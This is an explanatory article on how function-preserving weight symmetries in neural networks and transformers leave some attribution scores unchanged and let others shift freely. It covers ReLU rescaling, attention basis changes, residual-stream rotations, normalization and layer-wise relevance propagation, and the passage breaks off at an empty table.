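# How network symmetries make neural attribution scores non-unique

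## How can an attribution score change when the network's behaviour does not?

An attribution score measures how much one part of a neural network, or one part of its input, contributed to the network's output. Researchers use these scores to find the words that drove a classification, or to choose which internal units to delete from a model that is too large. Many of the scores depend on the network's weights, but two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. Some attribution scores will be the same for both networks, while others can differ by any factor.

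Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations, they determine a function from inputs to outputs, but the function does not determine the weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe the relation as a map from weight settings to functions, and in many architectures that map sends a whole set of weight settings to one function. A network with one input and two weights is enough to see it:

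f(x) = v · relu(w · x)

The relu operation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take w = 2, v = 3 and the input x = 1. The hidden unit computes relu(2) = 2, and multiplying by v gives the output 6. Now take w = 20 and v = 0.3. The hidden unit computes 20, and the output is again 6. The two settings give the same output for every x, because relu(c · z) = c · relu(z) for any positive c, so multiplying w by c (here 10) and dividing v by c leaves the output unchanged. But at x = 1 the unit's activation, its value after relu, has gone from 2 to 20.

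### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can also be changed internally without changing their behaviour. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector per token. That vector begins the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Each layer adds to this sum twice, first the output of a set of attention heads and then the output of an MLP.

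An attention head carries information from one position to another using four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns the vectors at the current and all earlier positions into keys. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives one number per position. Softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their sum, giving positive proportions that add up to one. The value matrix W_V produces a value vector at each position. The head averages the value vectors in those proportions, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream.

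The MLP is a wider version of the toy network. It applies one matrix, then an elementwise nonlinearity such as relu, then a second matrix. When people talk about neurons, they usually mean its hidden units.

Modern transformers normalize the residual stream before each of these blocks. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix maps the final residual stream to logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

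The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, as with w and v.

### Scores for inputs, components and weights

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they score input features, internal components such as neurons and heads, or training examples. Methods for shrinking networks also score individual weights or blocks of weights. Similar techniques are used for all of these targets. The one that requires the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one number varies and the others stay fixed.

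It is easy to speak of "the gradient" as though there were only one. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, keeps apart the gradients with respect to the input, an activation, a weight and a mask (an artificial multiplier on a component's output, normally set to 1). They measure sensitivity to different variables, and rescaling affects them differently. For the toy network at x = 1:

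| Quantity | w = 2, v = 3 | w = 20, v = 0.3 | Effect of w → c·w, v → v/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 | none |
| Gradient for the input x | 6 | 6 | none |
| Hidden activation | 2 | 20 | multiplies it by c |
| Gradient for the activation | 3 | 0.3 | divides it by c |
| Activation × its gradient | 6 | 6 | none |
| Gradient for the weight w | 3 | 0.3 | divides it by c |
| Weight w × its gradient | 6 | 6 | none |

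The products stay the same because one factor grows as the other shrinks. The mask gradient is also 6 in both copies, since scaling the unit's output by a mask m makes the network's output 6m. The unit's direct logit attribution is 6 in both copies too, if we treat the toy output as a logit. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the amounts that each component's output adds to it through the unembedding. This split is possible because the final residual stream is a sum, although normalization complicates this. Here the sum has a single term, activation times v.

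Rescaling would not change how hidden units rank if it multiplied every unit's score by the same factor, but each unit can be rescaled separately. For example, a second hidden unit with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight 1 contributes 5 to the output, while the first unit contributes 6. The second unit ranks higher by activation, 5 to 2, but rescaling only the first unit by 10 puts the first ahead, 20 to 5. The same rescaling has the opposite effect on the ranking by weight gradient, where the first unit's score falls from 3 to 0.3 and the second's stays at 1. Activation times gradient gives 6 for the first unit and 5 for the second both before and after rescaling.

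*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing units from networks, proves that rescaling units can put them in any order of activation variance across inputs, a common pruning criterion, provided no variance is zero. Scaling a unit by s multiplies its variance by s², while dividing its outgoing weights by s keeps the network's behaviour the same. Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights therefore gives a score that doesn't depend on the unit's scale.

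### Symmetries, orbits and what stays the same

A function-preserving reparameterization is a change of weights that leaves the output the same for every input. A family of these changes, such as multiplying w by any positive c and dividing v by c, is a symmetry, which some papers call gauge freedom. The orbit of a network is the set of all weight settings that the symmetry can reach from it. In the toy network, the orbit is all pairs (w, v) with w positive and w · v = 6.

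A quantity is invariant under a symmetry if none of the symmetry's reparameterizations change it. The product w · v and the input gradient are both invariant. A quantity is equivariant if it changes in a known way, so anyone who knows the reparameterization can recover the old value from the new one. The weight gradient is equivariant, since multiplying the new value, 0.3, by the scale factor, 10, recovers the old value, 3. This requires knowing the scale factor. Someone who downloads a trained model gets only one point on the orbit and has nothing that identifies another point as the original.

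One solution is to agree on a canonical form, a single version of the network picked from its orbit by a stated rule. If the rule is that w and v must be equal, both copies of the toy network become w = v = √6 ≈ 2.45, and the weight gradient is 2.45 for both. Under the rule w = 1, the canonical form has v = 6, and the gradient is 6. Either rule makes the score reproducible, but the score still depends partly on the rule chosen.

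A score can be invariant under one symmetry but not another. Replacing the hidden unit with two identical units, each with w = 2 and v = 1.5, leaves the function unchanged, but one unit with an activation-times-gradient score of 6 becomes two units with a score of 3 each. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer acts on the hidden activations in only three basic ways: scaling units, duplicating them, and adding extra ones whose effects cancel (or undoing any of these). In experiments on XOR, a two-input logic task, they built networks that compute exactly the same function but whose hidden activations give nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs.

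An orbit doesn't have to contain every weight setting that gives the same function. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit, relu(a·x + b). When a = 0, the unit outputs zero for every input whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

### Implementation invariance

Scores on inputs can be held to a stricter requirement that does not depend on listing symmetries. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if their implementations differ. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions to any two functionally equivalent networks. They argue that attribution to inputs means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that does not refer to the implementation.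 They add that training may reach either of two equivalent weight settings depending on its random starting point, and that this should not affect the explanation.

Gradients with respect to the input satisfy the axiom, and the reason is the definition of a derivative. The gradient for an input feature is the limit of

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

as h shrinks to zero. Only outputs appear in this expression. If two networks have equal outputs everywhere, the fractions are equal for every h, and so are the limits. Software computes the gradient by another route, multiplying local derivatives backwards through the layers, and those local derivatives do depend on the weights: 3 × 2 in one copy of the toy network, 0.3 × 20 in the other. The chain rule guarantees that the products agree.

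Any score computed only from input gradients also satisfies the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, this gives 6 for both copies of the toy network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, extends the same reasoning to gradient times input and to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Methods that replace derivatives with other backward rules, such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, can violate the axiom.

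The guarantee has three conditions. The comparison must keep the rest of the set-up fixed, including the baseline, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states in its proof for a causal variant of the method. It must also use the same output, because a logit and a probability are different functions of the input and have different gradients. Finally, the networks must agree on every input, not just on a test set. For example, the network relu(12x − 6) matches the toy network at x = 0 and x = 1, but its input gradient at x = 1 is 12.

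A score can pass the test and still be bad. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the plain gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output even though it caused it.

The axiom does not extend to hidden units or weights. Two functionally equivalent networks share their inputs, but one may have a hidden unit with no counterpart in the other, as in the duplicated-unit example. For components and weights, the workable requirement is the weaker one that scores be invariant under a specified symmetry.

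### When the dependence matters

Whether a score should be invariant depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) states that a statistic must be invariant if people interpret it as a property of the input-output function, but need not be if they interpret it as a property of one chosen system of hidden coordinates. "This unit matters more than that one for what the model does" is a claim about the function. The ranking by raw activation cannot support it, because a copy of the model that computes the same function gives the opposite ranking.

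This can happen in real pipelines, because some compression methods rescale a network's weights without changing its function, and a later step may then use gradients to decide which heads to remove. Kim tested this combination on the language model ELECTRA, fitted to a sentiment-classification task. Two copies that differed only in the scaling of their weights made identical predictions, but their gradient rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After removal, one copy classified 50.92% of the validation examples correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and the other 94.84%. This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, so it is not typical.

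Attribution scores can correctly differ between two networks that compute the same function when the scores describe the stored weights, such as how the next training step will change them. Suppose a training step raises the toy network's output at x = 1 by moving each weight by 0.01 times its gradient. If w = 2 and v = 3, the step changes them to 2.03 and 3.02, and the output rises from 6 to about 6.13. If w = 20 and v = 0.3, the same step changes them to 20.003 and 0.5, and the output rises from 6 to about 10. The two copies compute the same function before the step but different functions after it. A weight gradient that was the same for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

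*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known precedent for this distinction. It uses the same ReLU rescaling to make a trained network's minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, which challenges the idea that flat minima explain why networks perform well on new data.

The forum post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* finds that very little structure survives if we demand invariance under every reversible change of internal coordinates. Near any given point, the only structure left in a layer is the rank of its matrix of derivatives, roughly the number of independent directions that pass through it. Sparsity, which much interpretability work looks for, is lost because some choice of coordinates makes any layer sparse.

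The architecture limits which changes to a hidden layer preserve the network's function. In a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next matrix, so no single hidden coordinate is special. With an elementwise relu, rotating before the relu and rotating back afterwards generally gives a different function, though one can still rescale or reorder the units and undo the change in the next matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe the result as a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training makes special, so that single coordinates can carry meaning. There is therefore more reason to score a single relu neuron than a single coordinate of a linear layer, even though the size of the neuron's activation remains arbitrary.

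## Which changes to a transformer's weights leave its outputs unchanged?

If a network multiplies two matrices W and V with nothing between them, we can replace them with WA and A⁻¹V, for any invertible matrix A, without changing the function the network computes, because WV = (WA)(A⁻¹V). Most of a transformer's symmetries come from this identity. In a transformer, nearby nonlinearities, normalization, and rotations that depend on a token's position limit which A will work.

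Below, activations are row vectors, so a layer with weight matrix W turns x into xW, and d is the width of the residual stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, divides the matrices into readers and writers. Readers (W_Q, W_K, W_V, the MLP's first matrix and the unembedding) take their input from the residual stream. Writers (the token embedding, W_O and the MLP's second matrix) put their output into it.

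### Changes of basis inside an attention head

Take the vector x at the current position and the vector y at an earlier one. Before softmax, and apart from the division by √d_k, the head's score for this pair is

(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

where d_k is the width of the queries and keys. Replace W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The middle becomes W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and A cancels. Zhao and colleagues give this as a symmetry for every invertible d_k × d_k matrix, so each head has d_k² free parameters here. The earlier example of doubling one matrix and halving the other is the special case A = 2I. If the queries and keys have biases, the biases must change along with their matrices.

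The value and output matrices form a second pair. Averaging the value vectors is linear, so the head's output depends on these matrices only through their product W_V W_O. Replacing W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹W_O leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix B. This gives another d_v² free parameters, where d_v is the width of the values. Reordering the heads of a layer also leaves its output unchanged, because the layer adds up the heads' outputs.

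The function therefore determines the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O but not the four individual matrices. Kim concludes that a measurement of one matrix describes the stored representation rather than the head, which is why rescaling can reorder head scores. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the query weights are unnecessary. Dropping them would remove over 8% of the parameters outside the embeddings and output layer. They trained GPT-3-small architectures from scratch to test the idea.

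Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The score becomes x W_Q R W_Kᵀ yᵀ, where R depends on the distance between the two positions. Replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_Kᵀ with A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ now puts R between A and A⁻¹, which cancel only if A R A⁻¹ = R at every distance. RoPE splits the d_k coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, so a matrix that commutes with all these rotations can only rotate and scale each pair separately, which still allows uniform scaling. Such a matrix has two parameters per pair, so the query–key freedom falls from d_k² parameters per head to d_k, or from 16,384 to 128 for a head of width 128. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports the same reduction. RoPE does not act on the values, so the value–output freedom is unchanged.

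Grouped-query attention restricts both pairs, because several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. If one query head changes basis by A, the shared key matrix must compensate, so every other query head in the group has to use the same A. Likewise, the group's output matrices must all compensate for the same B. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key–value heads, each of width 128. With rotary embeddings and sharing, the query–key pairs in a layer have 8 × 128 = 1,024 free parameters. Thirty-two independent heads without rotary embeddings would have 524,288.

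### Shifts that softmax cancels

Adding the same number c to every entry of a list z does not change its softmax:

e^(z_i + c) / Σ e^(z_j + c) = e^c · e^(z_i) / (e^c · Σ e^(z_j)) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The number can vary from input to input as long as it is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so we can add any vector a to every column of the unembedding. If h is the vector that the unembedding receives, each logit goes up by h · a and the probabilities don't change. This gives d free parameters, where d is the length of a. It preserves the function only if we count the probabilities as the network's output, since the logits do change, and direct logit attributions change with them.

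Attention also uses softmax, whose output is unchanged when the same number is added to every score. In a model without rotary embeddings, the score of a query q against a key computed from input y is q · (yW_K) + q · b_K, where b_K is the key bias. The second term is the same at every position, so softmax cancels it, and b_K can take any value without changing the model's outputs. Rotary embeddings break this symmetry because they rotate the bias by a different amount at each position.

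A value bias b_V adds the same constant, b_V W_O, to the layer's output for every input, because the attention proportions add up to one. We can move any part of that constant into the layer's output bias without changing the total, so how much of the output belongs to a head and how much to the bias is partly a matter of convention. GPT-2 has all of these biases and Llama-3.1-8B has none.

### Reordering and rescaling MLP units

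An MLP computes relu(xW₁ + b)W₂. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the m hidden units. Because relu acts on each unit separately, relu(zP) = relu(z)P, and so

relu((xW₁ + b)P) PᵀW₂ = relu(xW₁ + b) P Pᵀ W₂ = relu(xW₁ + b)W₂

Reordering the m neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, together with their weights and biases, leaves the outputs unchanged for any elementwise nonlinearity. The m! possible orderings form a discrete set, so permutation adds no continuous parameters. But a label such as "neuron 1,204" identifies a particular neuron only within one stored copy of the model.

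Whether rescaling a unit's weights leaves the outputs unchanged depends on the nonlinearity. For ReLU, the rule from the toy network applies to each unit separately, and the unit's bias scales along with its incoming weights. The rule fails for GELU, the smooth function similar to ReLU that GPT-2 uses. GELU(2) is about 1.954 and GELU(20) is 20.000, so multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by about 10.23 instead of 10.

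Llama-style models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, with three matrices:

(SiLU(xW_g) ⊙ xW_u) W_d

SiLU is another smooth nonlinearity, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The branch through W_u, the "up" matrix, has no nonlinearity, so multiplying column j of W_u by a nonzero number c_j and row j of W_d by 1/c_j leaves the output unchanged. c_j can be positive or negative, so the function determines neither the scale nor the sign of a SwiGLU unit's activation. An ordinary MLP lacks this sign freedom because relu(−z) is not −relu(z), and Sweeney notes that the same is true of GELU and SiLU. A permutation of SwiGLU units must reorder W_g, the gate matrix, along with W_u and W_d.

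### Moving gains and removing means

Write n(h) for the residual vector after normalization but before the learned gain γ and, in LayerNorm, the learned bias β. The next reader W, with bias b, then computes

(n(h) diag(γ) + β) W + b = n(h) (diag(γ) W) + (βW + b)

We can therefore absorb the gain into the reader by storing diag(γ)W as its matrix and βW + b as its bias, then setting the gain to one and the normalization bias to zero. We must apply this change, called gain absorption, to every matrix that reads from the same normalization, such as W_Q, W_K and W_V together, or W_g and W_u together. We can also divide each gain by a nonzero number of our choice and multiply the matching row of each reader by the same number. This preserves the function and gives d free parameters per normalization layer. These changes shift magnitude between gains and weights, so they change any score that uses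 the size or gradient of either.

Two design choices interfere with absorbing a normalization layer's gain into the weights that follow it. First, GPT-2 uses the same matrix, transposed, for its token embedding and unembedding. The final gain belongs only in the unembedding, so absorbing it requires storing two separate matrices. Absorbing the final β also requires an output bias, which GPT-2 lacks. Second, BERT normalizes after adding each block's output, and the normalized vector becomes the residual stream. The gain therefore affects the next addition as well as the next block's input, so changing that block's input weights cannot compensate for removing the gain.

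LayerNorm allows another change because it subtracts the mean. Adding the same number to all d coordinates of the residual stream has no effect on the outputs, since every component that reads the stream, including the unembedding, receives it only after the subtraction. A matrix W that writes to the stream can therefore be replaced by W + a**1**ᵀ, where **1** = (1, …, 1) and a is any column vector, which gives one free parameter for each row of W. The usual choice is to subtract each row's mean from that row, so that W writes nothing along **1**.

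Once LayerNorm's gain and bias are absorbed into the matrix W that reads its output, W receives n(h), whose coordinates sum to zero. Adding the same number to every entry in a column of W therefore leaves the output unchanged. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so with it, both this change and the matching change to the weights that write to the residual stream would alter the output.

### Rotating the residual stream

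We can also change the coordinates of the residual stream. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (QQᵀ = I), which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If we multiply every writer by Q on the right and every reader by Qᵀ on the left, the stream carries hQ instead of h, and each reader still computes (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. The queries, keys, values and MLP activations are therefore unchanged, and only the coordinates of the stream differ.

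Before the readers receive the stream vector h, RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length. An orthogonal Q preserves lengths, so n(hQ) = n(h)Q, and Q passes through the normalization unchanged. A change of basis that stretched some directions more than others would change the divisor by an amount that depends on the input, and no fixed change to the readers could correct for that. Once the gains are absorbed, any orthogonal Q works, which gives d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. Sweeney notes that the compression methods SliceGPT and QuaRot rely on this.

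The whole network must use the same Q, because each block adds its output to the existing stream, and the two must be in the same coordinates for the sum to make sense. Van Nierop (2024) points out in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that each block could have its own rotation if each skip connection, which carries the old stream forward, had its own matrix.

With the gains left in place, the freedom shrinks a great deal. The normalization receives hQ and multiplies each coordinate by a new gain γ′, giving n(h) Q diag(γ′). For the readers to undo the change, this has to equal n(h) diag(γ) Q for every h, which requires

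diag(γ′) = Qᵀ diag(γ) Q

The right-hand side must be diagonal because a gain is a list of d numbers, which can't store off-diagonal entries. For example, rotating two coordinates with gains 1 and 2 by 45 degrees fails because it gives a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. In general, the columns of Q must be eigenvectors of diag(γ), the directions that it only stretches. If the gains all differ, those directions are the coordinate axes, so Q can only swap axes and flip their signs.

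Sweeney proved that for a whole RMSNorm transformer, the orthogonal changes that keep the gains explicit are exactly the signed permutations, of which there are 2^d · d!. These permutations reorder the gains without changing their signs. Two coordinates can still mix if they have equal gains in every normalization layer that reads the stream. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Within a single layer, up to 345 coordinates shared a gain with another coordinate, but no two coordinates matched across all layers.

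LayerNorm allows fewer changes than RMSNorm, whether the gains are absorbed or explicit. Q must commute with subtracting the mean, which it does if Q**1** = **1**, because hQ then has the same mean as h. (Q**1** = −**1** also works, since LayerNorm turns −h into −n(h).) With the gains absorbed, Q can be any rotation of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to **1**, which gives (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters. Karasan used this class for Pythia-1B, a LayerNorm model, and all orthogonal matrices for four RMSNorm models. With explicit gains, Sweeney finds that LayerNorm allows permutations and one global sign flip, which also negates β. Flipping only some coordinates is not allowed because it changes the mean. For example, flipping the second coordinate of (3, 1) changes the mean from 2 to 1.

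We can avoid LayerNorm's restriction on rotations by centring the output of every component that writes to the residual stream, so that the stream always has mean zero. Its standard deviation then equals its root mean square, so we can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing any output. Every rotation is then available, but this replacement changes the architecture as well as the weights.

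An RMSNorm checkpoint with distinct gains allows more than signed permutations, because absorbing the gains and then rotating also leaves the function unchanged. Signed permutations are useful when the gains must stay where they are and each coordinate must map to a single coordinate, so that a list of the ten highest-scoring coordinates maps to another list of ten. A general rotation turns each old coordinate into a mixture of all the new ones. An unmodified GPT-2 is more restricted if its embedding and unembedding must remain one matrix, because the last gain must then stay explicit, and that alone rules out the continuous rotations.

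### The exact symmetries

In this table, m is the number of hidden units in an MLP, and "head" means a key–value head where query heads share one.

| Change | Condition | Free parameters | Scores it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one vector to every column of the unembedding | The output is probabilities, not logits | d | Direct logit attributions |
| Change the key bias | No rotary embeddings | d_k per head | Attention scores before softmax |
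| Move a value bias into the output bias | The layer has both biases | d_v per head | The split between a head and the bias |
| Move gains into the next matrices | Normalization comes before the block | d per normalization layer | Sizes and gradients of gains and readers |
| Add multiples of **1** to what writers produce | LayerNorm | One per row of each writer | Raw component outputs, and logit scores that skip the mean subtraction |
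| Add a constant to a reader's column | LayerNorm, gain and bias absorbed | One per column of each reader | Reader weight sizes, and the same logit scores |
| Rotate the residual stream | RMSNorm, gains absorbed | d(d − 1)/2 | Scores of single stream coordinates |
| Rotate the stream, keeping **1** fixed | LayerNorm, gains absorbed | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 | Scores of single stream coordinates |
| Reorder stream coordinates and flip any signs | RMSNorm, distinct gains explicit | None (2^d · d! choices) | Coordinate names and signs |
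| Reorder stream coordinates, with one global flip | LayerNorm, distinct gains explicit | None (2 · d! choices) | Coordinate names and the common sign |
| Change the query–key basis | Shared within a group of query heads | d_k² per head, or d_k with rotary embeddings | Scores from queries, keys, W_Q or W_K |
| Change the value–output basis | Shared within a group of query heads | d_v² per head | Scores from values, W_V or W_O |
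| Reorder heads | Grouped heads stay with their group | None | Head names |
| Reorder MLP units | Elementwise nonlinearity | None (m! choices) | Neuron names |
| Rescale MLP units by positive numbers | ReLU | m per MLP | Activation sizes, weight gradients |
| Rescale the up branch by nonzero numbers | SwiGLU | m per MLP | Activation sizes and signs, weight gradients |

The changes in these rows act on different parts of the network and can be combined. For example, Sweeney proves that relabeling the residual stream and relabeling the MLP units do not interfere with each other. Rotating the stream therefore never changes a neuron's activation, but rescaling the neuron's own weights can.

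### How much of the network is redundant

In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) prove that the only symmetries of standard multi-head attention are an invertible query–key change and an invertible value–output change for each head, together with reordering the heads. They also show that two equivalent networks must have the same attention weights, up to the order of the heads, and that the query–key and value–output changes are independent of each other. Rotary embeddings allow fewer query–key changes, as derived above.

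The theorem assumes that the projection matrices have full column rank, so that each head uses all of its dimensions. It also assumes head-wise attention controllability, which roughly means that suitable inputs can vary each head's attention pattern separately. Nearly all weight settings satisfy the rank condition, but some of practical interest don't. If pruning has set a head's W_O to zero, its query, key and value matrices can take any values without changing the model's outputs, which is far more freedom than the theorem allows.

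Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. With 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and heads of width 64, the count is 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, about 1% of the model. Their characterization is complete only for the attention heads, because the group in the theorem does not include rotations of the residual stream, reordering of MLP units or shifts of biases.

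The word "gauge" comes from physics, where it refers to changes in a mathematical description that alter nothing observable. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) applied the term to transformers, treating the network's function as the observable. Later in 2024, van Nierop combined the attention changes with rotations that fix **1** and counted 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2, the sum of the 1,179,648 above and 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 for the rotations. He gives no rule for the learned gains, so the 293,761 holds only after absorbing them.

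Van Nierop's figure of 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA is too high because it includes the full query–key freedom for every head, which LLaMA's rotary embeddings restrict. With 80 layers of 64 heads of width 128, the query–key part should be about 0.66 million instead of 84 million, which brings the total to roughly 118 million. All these counts also omit the smaller entries in the table. In GPT-2, the LayerNorm gains before the attention and MLP blocks add 24 × 768 = 18,432, and the mean direction in those blocks' output weights and biases adds another 46,104.

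### Exact symmetries, approximate ones and rounding error

Some changes are only approximate symmetries, which alter the function slightly. For example, halving all the weights that write to the residual stream halves the stream, and RMSNorm cancels this factor only approximately. Implementations divide by √(mean square + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and ε does not scale with the stream. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and the mean square is 1, halving the stream shrinks the normalized vector by about 0.0015%. If the mean square is only 10⁻⁴, halving shrinks the vector by 11%.

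Rotating the residual stream while leaving unequal normalization gains in place is also only an approximate symmetry, with an error determined by how widely the gains are spread (Han, 2026, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*). Kim excludes such near-symmetries from the main evidence because, if a rewrite alters the function even slightly, a change in an attribution score may be a correct response to the new function.

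Even an exact symmetry does not give identical outputs on a computer. Models often run in float32, a number format with about seven significant digits. Reordering coordinates changes the order of additions, and rotating them changes the numbers being added, so the rounding differs, and these differences build up over the layers. Researchers therefore check that the outputs agree to within a small tolerance.

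Sweeney applied random admissible relabelings to seven models in float32 and recorded the largest change in any logit on five short prompts, or five images for the vision model. This largest change ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for ViT-B/16 to 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama-2-7B-chat. Karasan applied 25 rotations, which mix all the coordinates, and found that every generated token stayed the same on ten test prompts and relative logit errors stayed below 10⁻⁴.

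Changes that are not symmetries can alter a transformer's outputs substantially. As a control, Sweeney flipped the signs of GPT-2's residual stream coordinates independently, which does not preserve the outputs under LayerNorm. One logit changed by 105.8, more than 800,000 times the largest error from a valid change. In a second control, Sweeney imitated a coding mistake by adding output biases to the first layer of TinyLlama, an RMSNorm model that normally has none, and then applying a signed permutation to everything except those biases. The logits changed by up to 10.1. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Wang and Wang found that valid changes to attention weights preserved the outputs to machine precision, while invalid ones produced large errors.

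Choosing the tolerance still takes some judgement. Kim turns off TF32, a faster but less precise multiplication mode on graphics processors, before checking the outputs. Even so, in one test on GPT-2-large, rounding alone changed the top next-token prediction in 0.0492% of cases. Kim's published code stops with an error if a logit changes by more than 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of predictions change, and it compares gradients only after the outputs pass both checks.

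The algebra proves that two networks agree on every input. Comparing their outputs on a handful of prompts can't prove this, but it can catch errors in carrying out the algebra, such as a forgotten bias. A small logit difference doesn't distinguish an exact symmetry from a good approximation, because halving a large residual stream could also produce a small difference, through the ε in the normalization layers. Repeating the comparison in float64, which keeps about sixteen digits, distinguishes the two because rounding error shrinks by many orders of magnitude while the error from ε stays the same size.

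## Why can two identical functions get different scores for their inputs?

Scores that use only input gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead scores inputs by working backwards through the network's individual operations, so rearranging those operations can change the scores even if the function stays the same.

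### How LRP divides an output

LRP starts by giving the output a relevance equal to its value. At each operation, a local rule then divides the relevance of the result among the numbers that produced it. Most rules conserve relevance, meaning the shares add up to the amount divided. An input's score is the total relevance that reaches it.

In a linear layer, a unit with activation a_i and a weight w_ij to unit j contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij to that unit. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

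R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

The basic rule is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, so the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight, and the z⁺-rule ignores negative ones. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit whose value and relevance are both 4. The basic rule gives them scores of 6 and −2. The γ-rule with γ = 0.25, a common setting, gives about 5.45 and −1.45, and the z⁺-rule gives 4 and 0.

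Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of rules as a design decision that needs justification. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), the researchers picked a separate combination of rules for each of three biological models. They chose each combination for its faithfulness, which they tested by masking the genes that a method ranked highly.

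Rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the toy network, doesn't change the scores these rules assign, except for a tiny effect through ε. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c multiplies every contribution to it by c, so the proportions stay the same. The input x gets a relevance of 6 in both copies of the toy network.

The basic rule gives the same input scores for all relu networks that compute the same function, as long as each bias keeps its own share of the relevance. Dividing both sides of the rule by the activation a_i gives R_i/a_i = Σ_j w_ij (R_j/z_j), where z_j is unit j's total input. This is the chain rule for gradients, with relevance divided by activation in place of the gradient. The input scores are therefore gradient times input, which depends only on the function and its input.

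Other rules and operations don't reduce to the chain rule in this way. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP and DeepLift can give identical functions different scores because they use finite differences instead of derivatives, and finite differences do not obey the chain rule in general.

### One product, grouped in two ways

Transformers multiply activations by other activations, such as queries by keys and attention weights by values. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to attention, splits the relevance of each such product equally between its two factors. The scores therefore depend on the order of multiplication, as You, Zeng and colleagues show with the function x₁x₂x₃ in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025).

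If the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁x₂ gets 12, which is then split into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
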